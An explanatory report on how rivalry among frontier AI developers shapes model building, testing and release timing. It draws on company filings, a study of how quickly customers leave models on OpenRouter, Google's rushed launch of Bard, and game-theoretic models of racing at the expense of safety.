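# How competition shapes the way frontier AI developers build and release their models

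## What developers decide when they build and release a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A few companies train the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms. People in the field call these companies frontier developers, or labs. They compete for many of the same customers and often release new models within weeks of one another.

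Critics of the industry, some of them former employees, say this rivalry leads labs to build larger models than they otherwise would, test them for less time, and reward pleasing answers over correct ones. Defenders reply that rivalry gives users better models at lower prices. Companies make the decisions in dispute at different stages of a model's development, some many months before the public hears of the model and some in the last week before release.

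### From raw text to a product

Outsiders see little of this work. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring scheme that credits a developer only for a clear and complete account of every step that substantively changes the model. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tries to give such an account. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team documents six models and releases them with their data, code, logs and intermediate versions, so the largest model is convenient to follow from start to finish.

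Pretraining comes first and takes most of the compute (computing capacity) that a lab spends on a model. The model starts as a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. A training program feeds it text and adjusts the parameters to make the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next more probable. After enough training, a model given "The capital of France is" puts most of its probability on "Paris". The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. The team used software to generate about 10 trillion tokens of its training text because the supply of good human writing is limited.

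Before training starts, a lab has to decide how large the model will be, how much text to train it on and which text to use. Because mistakes are expensive, the K2 Team first ran small experiments and chose its mix of data by the benchmark scores (results on standard tests) it predicted for a full-sized model. Decisions about size also involve more than the total number of parameters. The flagship activates only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so producing an answer takes far less computation than the total would suggest. Competition could affect these decisions if a lab chose its model's size and data to overtake a rival's score when its own customers would have been content with a smaller model.

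Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model may respond to a question with five more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Many labs now add a phase between the two, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls any such phase "midtraining" while noting that the term has no standard definition. The datasets usually get smaller and more specialised at each step. The K2-Horizon flagship used 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, and 330 billion for the demonstrations in post-training.

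Post-training mainly uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its flagship, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It then merged them into one model and used demonstrations to repair the remaining gaps. In reinforcement learning, the lab decides what earns the reward, whether that is a correct proof, working code, a user's approval or an honest "I don't know".

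Explaining that last choice requires three terms, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a user asks what year a small town's bridge opened, and the model has no reliable record of the date.

- A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact. The model answers "1934", and the bridge opened in 1951.
- Grounding ties the answer to a source that the model can consult. It looks up the county's register of bridges, answers "1951" and links to the page.
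- Abstention means declining to answer. The model replies that it does not know the year.

Grounding adds a search and a delay to each answer, and abstention leaves the user without an answer. A lab that fears losing users to a rival whose model answers faster or more readily may therefore have a reason to do less of both. Pretraining alone does not produce either behaviour. The K2 Team, for example, made abstention a separate training target alongside instruction following.

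Labs evaluate a model throughout development to find out what to fix next. The K2 Team describes checking safety at the end, after making the model efficient to run. Commercial labs typically report their tests in a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Many labs have also published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before they go further. A lab has to decide how many weeks testing lasts and which results can stop a launch. If the launch date is fixed, the last step has the least room to overrun.

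When developers release a model, they decide who can use it as well as when. A lab can admit a few trusted testers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download, as the K2 Team did. Wider access brings in more revenue but exposes the lab to more misuse. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its share prospectus of October 2026, estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Stricter vetting of customers before giving them access would have reduced that revenue somewhat.

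Work on a model continues after launch. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, add filters, restrict a feature or withdraw it. A lab that has published the weights can issue a better version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Some repairs are small. When the K2 Team found that its smaller models tended to fall into repetitive loops, it added a brief round of training on examples of that fault. A lab must still choose whether to assign staff to repairing a model already on sale or to working on the next one.

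### How the developers earn their money

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their income from customers who pay to use their models, though they reach those customers in different ways. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based access for software developers, and advertising. Developers with usage-based access connect to the models through an application programming interface (API). For instance, a firm that offers a legal research tool sends each query to the lab's servers and pays by the amount of text processed.

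OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a person familiar with the figures told The Information (*OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Most of its revenue now comes from businesses, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in November (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Advertising, a new source of revenue, was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August, about a fortieth of the company's total at the third-quarter pace.

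Anthropic sells no advertising. Its revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.585 billion in 2025, and reached $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Of that half-year revenue, $13.06 billion came from metered use and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to a Chinese analysis of the prospectus (华尔街见闻, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*). Heavy users of coding agents, programs that write and test software by themselves, are very important to the business. Corporate users without Anthropic's coding tool spent on average under $75 a month in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those with it spent about twenty times as much. Anthropic records the cost of serving free users as a sales and marketing expense because it treats free use as a way to find future customers.

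Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose advertising and cloud businesses can pay for a model that earns little by itself. Meta can also use advertising revenue this way, and xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Some Chinese developers, including MiniMax, publish the weights of strong models, which limits what others can charge for similar ones. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June but said the lead could be brief, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

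Some of these companies are partners as well as rivals. Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and resell its models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which, as Nolan notes, also compete with it for users. Some labs also have duties other than making a profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose.

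### How to tell that competition caused a decision

Competitive pressure here means the change in a developer's decision caused by what rivals do or what the developer expects them to do. If a lab tests a model for three weeks but would have tested it for eight without a close rival, competitive pressure shortened testing by five weeks. The three weeks can in principle be verified, but nobody observes how long the lab would have tested otherwise. Every claim about competition therefore depends on an estimate of what the developer would have done without it. Four kinds of evidence help with that estimate.

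Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. A lab may act shortly after a rival does, or shortly before everyone expects the rival to. This evidence is weak by itself because launches are frequent. If a lab's only rival released a model every eight weeks, on dates unrelated to the lab's own, about one in eight of the lab's launches would fall within a week after one of the rival's by chance. The gap must also be long enough for the lab to have made the change in response. Post-training the K2-Horizon flagship took 13.3 days of running time, not counting data preparation and waiting for machines, so a lab could plausibly answer a rival's launch with a retrained model a month or two later, but not with a new round of pretraining on that scale. When two launches are three days apart, the second lab can have changed only the date, the price or who gets access in response.

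*OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a brief in the business daily Yicai, describes OpenAI as behind Anthropic in business AI in the first half of 2026. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol and a product named ChatGPT Work, and its business sales overtook its consumer sales. The timing fits a response to Anthropic, but it fits equally well if OpenAI simply saw that it could make money from business customers.

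Internal documents and testimony are more direct evidence of motive. An email that reads "we ship on Thursday because they ship on Friday" would be strong evidence if its author wrote it before the launch and had a say in the date. Statements for outsiders need more caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Anthropic unwilling to adopt pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up) on its own. He also finds the company warning that rivals will beat it unless it automates AI research. This is good evidence of how Anthropic sees its position. But lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to cover anything that might go wrong, and a general warning does not show why a particular model came out in a particular month. Testimony after an accident can overstate the pressure from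 rivals, because a witness may find it more comfortable to blame them than to admit carelessness.

If a developer changes its conduct after a rival appears or pulls ahead, that is stronger evidence of competitive pressure when little else changed at the time, but usually a lot did. OpenAI began running advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, when Anthropic was growing very fast. But OpenAI had also just lost $21 billion in a year. By August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026), it was under growing pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion before an expected sale of shares. Investors would want a return on that sum even if OpenAI had no competitors. Their demands count as competitive pressure only to the extent that they come from the threat of customers or capital going elsewhere.

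The remaining method is to compare a lab with a developer under less pressure. Anthropic carries no advertising, so competition does not force every lab to carry it, but Anthropic has less need for advertising because it earns four fifths of its revenue from metered use. The K2 Team is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it is a university group that gives its models away, though it differs from the commercial labs in resources and purpose. It also chose its training data by predicted benchmark scores and reports where its models beat others of their size. Developers evidently pay attention to benchmarks even without paying customers, though academics also compete for standing.

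Evidence that competition drove a developer's choice may have other explanations. The choice may have been the best one technically. Comparing developers helps to check this, since a choice that developers with very different incentives all make probably owes more to engineering than to fear of a rival. The developer may also have wrongly believed that its tests were sufficient. Records from before the launch can show whether it overlooked a fault or knew about the fault and released the model anyway.

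A lab may also have made a choice because customers wanted it. This explanation is the hardest to separate from competition, because rivals put much of their pressure on a lab through its customers. One test is whether the lab would have made the same choice if those customers had nowhere else to go. A monopolist would still build coding agents for people who pay twenty times as much for them, but it is much less clear that it would cut three weeks of testing to please them. If a lab did cut those weeks while its customers were threatening to leave for a rival, their impatience was part of the competitive pressure.

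There is a good case that a rival influenced a lab's decision if a document from before the decision names the rival and the lab had enough time to respond. If the only evidence is timing, the claim remains unproven.

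## What a late model costs in customers and capital

A rival can make a developer hurry only if the developer loses something by being late. The developer may lose customers to a better model, or capital if investors conclude that it has fallen behind. One group of researchers has measured the loss of customers week by week in one part of the market. Nobody has measured the loss of capital so directly, but Anthropic's filings for its share sale in November 2026 contain many of the relevant figures.

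### How quickly customers leave a model

A trained model does not get worse with age, so customers usually leave it because something else has become more attractive. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast they leave on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to the models of almost every large developer. A software firm that buys through OpenRouter can change models by editing one line of code, and it pays the developer's list price plus a small fee. The paper uses weekly figures from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's pages, along with prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

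In one study, a version is a single set of trained weights with a release date. Its revenue each week is calculated by multiplying the tokens it reads and writes by its prices, and its share is that revenue divided by the revenue of all paid versions. A version counts as "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of versions on sale when it arrived. Losses are measured from its fourth week, because customers need some time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half of its share in the next twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks, and 96% after a year.

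GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024, reached 18% of revenue on the marketplace but had fallen below 1% a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

A model version that loses market share can keep most of its revenue if the market grows fast enough. Over a typical frontier version's first year, total revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had in its fourth week. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the same loss of share would have cut the median version's revenue by 67% to 78%.

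Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with one developer, and price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. To measure how much the alternatives had improved, Zhang and colleagues used versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed as a yardstick. They assume that these versions no longer gain or lose appeal for reasons of their own, and they attribute each fall in the yardstick to whichever versions gained. The four-fifths estimate is fairly robust to the minimum age chosen, staying between 76% and 90% for ages from 12 to 45 weeks, but it drops to 53% at 52 weeks.

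The evidence on single launches is much weaker. An existing version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival model came out, and by about 21% in four-week periods with no such launch nearby. Rivals release so often that there are few of these periods to compare with, and versions did not lose more share when the new rival was better. A developer can learn from these data how much share it loses by going months without releasing a new model, but not how much it will lose to a particular rival launch.

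### Why the decline is faster in some uses

Zhang and colleagues also derive the speed of decline from the way buyers choose. Suppose that each buyer weighs capability, price and some tastes of its own. If a version stands still while the alternatives improve, its share then falls at this rate:

rate of decline = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is the growth of the alternatives' capability. Capability is measured in standard deviations, the typical spread among models on sale. θ is estimated at 2.74, so a version one standard deviation better than another attracts about fifteen times the share at the same price. The frontier has been advancing by 1.03 standard deviations a year. For a version with a share of 1.6%, the rule gives a loss of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.78 log points a year. Losses in log points add, so a loss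 of 0.70 halves a share and a loss of 1.40 cuts it to a quarter. Measured without using θ or g, the loss to other products was 2.56.

If the rule is right, versions should lose ground fastest where buyers care most about capability. This can be tested because OpenRouter sorts its traffic by use. The last column of the table below applies each measured rate to a 13-week delay.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weekly decline (log points) | Weeks to lose half | Share kept after 13 weeks |
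|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 0.081 | 9 | 35% |
| Technology | 21.7% | 0.049 | 14 | 53% |
| Science | 10.3% | 0.047 | 15 | 54% |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 0.024 | 29 | 73% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.031 | 22 | 67% |
| Health | 0.8% | 0.018 | 38 | 79% |
| Translation | 0.9% | 0.000 | none measured | 100% |

Programming has both the most demanding buyers and the fastest decline. A coding agent that makes one bad edit may fail its whole task, so its owner has good reason to pay for a slightly better model. Across the twelve uses, the measured rates match the predicted ones on average. Translation is the clear exception, with a predicted loss of 0.032 log points a week and a measured loss of zero. Translation customers keep adopting a version for most of its first year. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12% of translation but only 0.2% of programming.

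Some labs face more pressure to release than others. A lab that depends on coding agents for revenue, as Anthropic largely does, has more to lose from a late model than one whose customers mostly translate documents.

### A successor that arrives 13 weeks late

Across all uses, a frontier version's revenue share falls by 0.070 log points a week, or about 7%. If a lab's next model is delayed by 13 weeks, from 1 March to 31 May, the old model's share falls by 0.91 log points, to about 40% of what it was. A model with 10% of the market on 1 March would have about 4% when its successor arrives.

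This slightly overstates the loss, since part of the 0.070 is share that versions lose to their own developers' newer models, and the delayed lab has no newer model. Market growth would also offset some of the lost revenue. If the whole market grew as fast as OpenRouter did, the old model would earn about a fifth less at the end of the 13 weeks. If the market grew at the slower pace of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the model would earn 41% to 47% less.

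OpenRouter's customers can also leave a model unusually easily, and many use the service for that reason. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly because they have to test a new model against their own systems. They also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. When OpenAI changes the default model in ChatGPT, the old version loses its traffic at once, but OpenAI keeps the subscriber. The loss from a late model is probably much smaller than 60% among such subscribers, but nobody has measured it on comparable data.

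### Whether a short lead pays

First-mover advantage is the extra customers, revenue or capital that a developer gains by releasing before its rivals. On OpenRouter, a one-week lead over an equally good rival brings very little of it, because customers need time to try a new version on their own work and adapt their software. They make only about 12% of their eventual move to the new version in the first week, a third within three weeks and two thirds within about two months.

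Zhang and colleagues calculate that, in a market where three equal developers each hold 27%, a developer that moved 0.3 standard deviations ahead would take 46%, while one that fell the same distance behind would drop to 14%. At the frontier's recent pace, 0.3 standard deviations is about three and a half months of progress.

A developer's lead also outlasts any one version, because the developer reuses that version's data, methods and pretrained models in the next one. After a release that put its developer clearly ahead, the lead shrank on average from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after twelve. The extra revenue did not measurably decline over that year, although the estimate is imprecise.

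Anthropic earned more on OpenRouter than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, though it was seldom the first to release. It made eight of the thirty frontier versions in that period, and the median one came out a week after a rival's frontier release. If the dates had been random, the typical gap would have been closer to four weeks. Anthropic may therefore have timed its launches to respond to rivals, but eight launches are too few to be sure.

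In an appendix, the authors model the race as a game between two equal developers. Each month, each one either pays a fixed cost to release its newest model or lets the old one age. In the solutions they never release in the same month, and they take turns in the lead. The authors class this as a game of preemption, in which a firm releases earlier than it would alone so as not to be beaten. When a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year. If the two pooled their profits, each would release three times. At a cost of 4% the numbers are 1.5 and 1.3, so here competition speeds up cheap releases more than expensive ones. (Between 1% and 3% the game has no stable solution of this kind.)

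### A verdict of too little investment

Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three quarters of what developers spend on versions in a year only replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. They conclude that developers still invest too little in capability, even though such a race looks wasteful.

The paper compares two effects of a better model. The developer takes profit from rivals, which adds nothing for society as a whole and pushes labs to overinvest. Buyers also get more value than they pay for, and the developer cannot collect that extra value, which pushes labs to underinvest. In the main estimate, the profit taken from rivals is 74% as large as the uncollected value, so a planner who cared about everyone in the market would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than the developer does. Under other assumptions about how buyers respond to prices, the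 74% ranges from 15% to 89%, so the uncollected value remains larger.

The sum covers developers' profits, buyers' gains and the cost of compute. It leaves out everyone else, including people defrauded with the help of an AI model and patients whose doctors relied on a false answer. Economists call such harms externalities because they fall on people other than the one who decides. The sum includes safety work only as a fixed cost of a release, along with evaluation and server setup. Because the economic model doesn't include accidents, a lab in it that halves its testing saves money, releases more often and makes society better off.

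Fairly small harms to outsiders would reverse the conclusion. A developer would be investing too much in a capability improvement if the harm to outsiders exceeded 17% of what the improvement was worth to the developer. Nobody has measured those harms in comparable terms, but Anthropic does not treat them as negligible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Much of a loss on that scale would fall on people who had never bought anything from Anthropic. The finding is sound for buyers and sellers, but it does not justify faster releases.

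### Google's turn from LaMDA to Bard

In May 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, but chose not to open it to the public as a general chatbot. From August 2022 Google let a limited number of people try it on a few narrow tasks in an app called AI Test Kitchen. By then Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers behind Google's chatbot work, had already left to found Character.AI.

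OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, were still defending caution at a staff meeting. Dean argued that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers could do more harm to its reputation.

On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and gave selected testers access. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. On 8 February Reuters pointed out that Bard, in a Google advertisement, had wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% that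 day, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

Google's change of course is good evidence of competitive pressure. It had held LaMDA back for eighteen months, which suggests it would have kept doing so without a rival, and Dean had explained the reason for caution before the change. Ten weeks was long enough to build a product around an existing model. Google may also have learned from ChatGPT's success that the public wanted chatbots and would put up with their mistakes. That could have changed its mind even if OpenAI had been no threat to its search business, so competition may not explain the whole change.

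The fall in the share price is harder to interpret. Investors may have sold because Google had rushed out a careless launch, or because they took the error as a sign that it was behind Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's presentation had come only a day earlier, so the share price alone is not enough to tell which. By the middle of May the shares were higher than before the error. Google also recovered from its late start and is now one of the three leading developers, but it had a very profitable search business to fund it while it caught up.

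### How investors' money turns into pressure to lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business. They have to raise money first and then earn it back with their models, and these steps depend on one another.

A lab has to spend the money, mostly on compute, before the model earns anything. With a large training run costing between $100 million and $1 billion, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version must reach annualised revenue of about $300 million to $3 billion within a month of launch to cover the cost of its own run. In practice, labs spread that cost over several versions released from one pretrained model.

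Anthropic's initial public offering raised more than any before it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale.

Labs reserve computing capacity years ahead, which commits them to paying for it. In its filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

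By 10 November, Anthropic's compute commitments totaled $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. If revenue stayed at that level, it would not quite cover the first year's payments.

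A lab can avoid betting on future revenue by committing to less compute in advance, but it then pays more for the compute it buys. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It attributed an operating loss of $567 million mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

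Revenue on that scale depends on customers who, in programming at least, leave quickly for a better model. Anthropic's third quarter is a modest test of how much this matters. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. A company of that size would probably have slowed anyway. Even so, it added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue while its models were, by his account, relatively weak, so falling somewhat behind for a few months did not drive its customers away.

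OpenAI has made commitments on a similar or larger scale. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly a hundred times the company's revenue for that year. Anthropic's commitments are about thirteen times its current annual revenue rate. The comparison is rough because Altman's figure is a year older and did not come from a securities filing.

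Alphabet is in a much easier position. It spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, out of revenue of just over $400 billion. It also earns money from its competitors. The $121.3 billion that Anthropic pays for Google's cloud is revenue for Alphabet, whichever company has the better model.

### Investors' demands and founders' control

Critics often say that investors force the labs to hurry, and the financial figures make this plausible. A lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars needs new capital or rapid growth, and investors can withhold the capital. Labs also compete directly for that capital. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that when Anthropic first filed in June 2026, some analysts argued that listing before OpenAI could be decisive because investors might not want two such offerings. Fortune (2026)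 cited reports at the time that private buyers' demand for OpenAI's shares had fallen. OpenAI has yet to list, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's head start reduced the capital available to OpenAI.

However, Anthropic's shareholders have very little say in how it is run. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that elects a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors could delay a model for safety without breaching a duty to maximise returns, but nothing in the structure requires them to. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards it as a body more for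 good governance than for AI safety.

Shareholders who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still sell their shares. Axios suggested in June that the company's legal form might lead some investors to value the stock lower, but the public offering gave little sign of that. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They ended the first day just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors had read about the founders' votes, the public benefit duty and the risk of human extinction, and still paid more than the company had asked two days earlier, though they might have paid even more for an ordinary company.

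A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could have afforded a quarter without releases. Suppose it had released nothing during the 13 weeks of its third quarter while its rivals carried on, and that all its customers were as mobile as OpenRouter's. For a developer with 27% of the market, the rule for declining shares gives a loss of 2.07 log points a year. At that rate, Anthropic would have ended the quarter with about 60% of its initial share. Its share would have averaged 22% below the initial level over the quarter, reducing revenue by about $3.7 billion. Winning the customers back might have cost about as much again. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, many times the combined amount.

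Anthropic's reserves would not cover a lasting loss of position. Reserves and the proceeds of the share sale total about $212 billion, less than half of what the company has committed to pay before the end of 2030. The need for capital therefore gives a lab a strong reason never to be a generation behind for long, but little reason to cut three weeks of testing from one model. Managers who fear falling that far behind may still hurry each launch.

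Founders with voting control and plenty of cash may still rush a release. When Google rushed out Bard in 2023, Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of its votes, and the company had more than $110 billion in cash and securities. No other shareholder could have forced Google to hurry. It did so because ChatGPT might harm its search business. Anthropic's founders, who have warned that rivals will beat the company unless it automates AI research, added in the November filing that its models may "imminently" speed up that research enough to meet a threshold in its own safety framework. If the extra requirements that come with that threshold delay a model, the founders will have the votes and the money to accept the delay.

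## Why rivals move faster than each would choose

Even founders with the votes and the money to delay a model cannot control what other labs do in the meantime. Economists study this problem with games, which are mathematical models in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than some other set of choices would. Labs could therefore all move faster than any of them would like, without any of them making a mistake.

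A game-theoretic model can show whether an argument about racing is sound and which facts about the industry the argument depends on. It cannot show why a real company did something, because the players in the model do whatever the assumed payoffs reward.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of avoiding disaster.

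A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4 a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1 it regards them as equally bad.

Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The winner depends mostly on talent and resources when µ is high, but a team can easily win by skimping on safety when µ is low.

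Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has made a disaster more likely by d. That costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

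s = µ / (n × e)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity lowers s because it makes a rival's victory more costly. Additional teams lower it because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

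| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3, and it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

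These patterns have exceptions. Ignorance is always safest in this game, but publishing every capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. More teams can also reduce the danger. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

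Lower enmity always helps, and Bova and colleagues examine one way to lower it, in which every firm pledges to donate part of its profits if it wins. If two firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value half as much as their own profit, their effective enmity falls to 0.67, and the chance of disaster when capabilities are public falls from 42% to 30%.

The game's results depend on the assumptions that safety work always slows a lab down and that the race has one winner. Real labs, however, sell one model after another, and customers move on from each model within months. Some safety work also helps sell a model. A coding agent that stays within its instructions is both safer and more useful to the company buying it, so a lab has no reason to skimp on that work to get ahead.

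The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to each other's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and they can hold each other to a safe pace if the risk is high enough.

### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total budget is split among more firms, each spends a larger part of its share on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

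Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose that a firm gains 50 from winning safely, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 35% if three firms race. The firm that reaches AGI then has an expected payoff of 0.65 × 50 − 0.35 × 100, or −2.5.

If one of the three firms drops out, the other two keep racing and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 30%, so the firm that left can expect to lose 30. If it stays, it can expect to lose 35 from catastrophe, but its one-in-three chance of the prize is worth about 11, so its expected net loss is about 24. The firm therefore stays, even though all three would be better off if nobody raced.

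Dziuda gave the same explanation in a 2026 account published by the Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so each may as well take part and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China.

Giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. In a market above the critical size, it also makes AGI more dangerous. Below that size, it makes AGI safer, because the firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with few firms.

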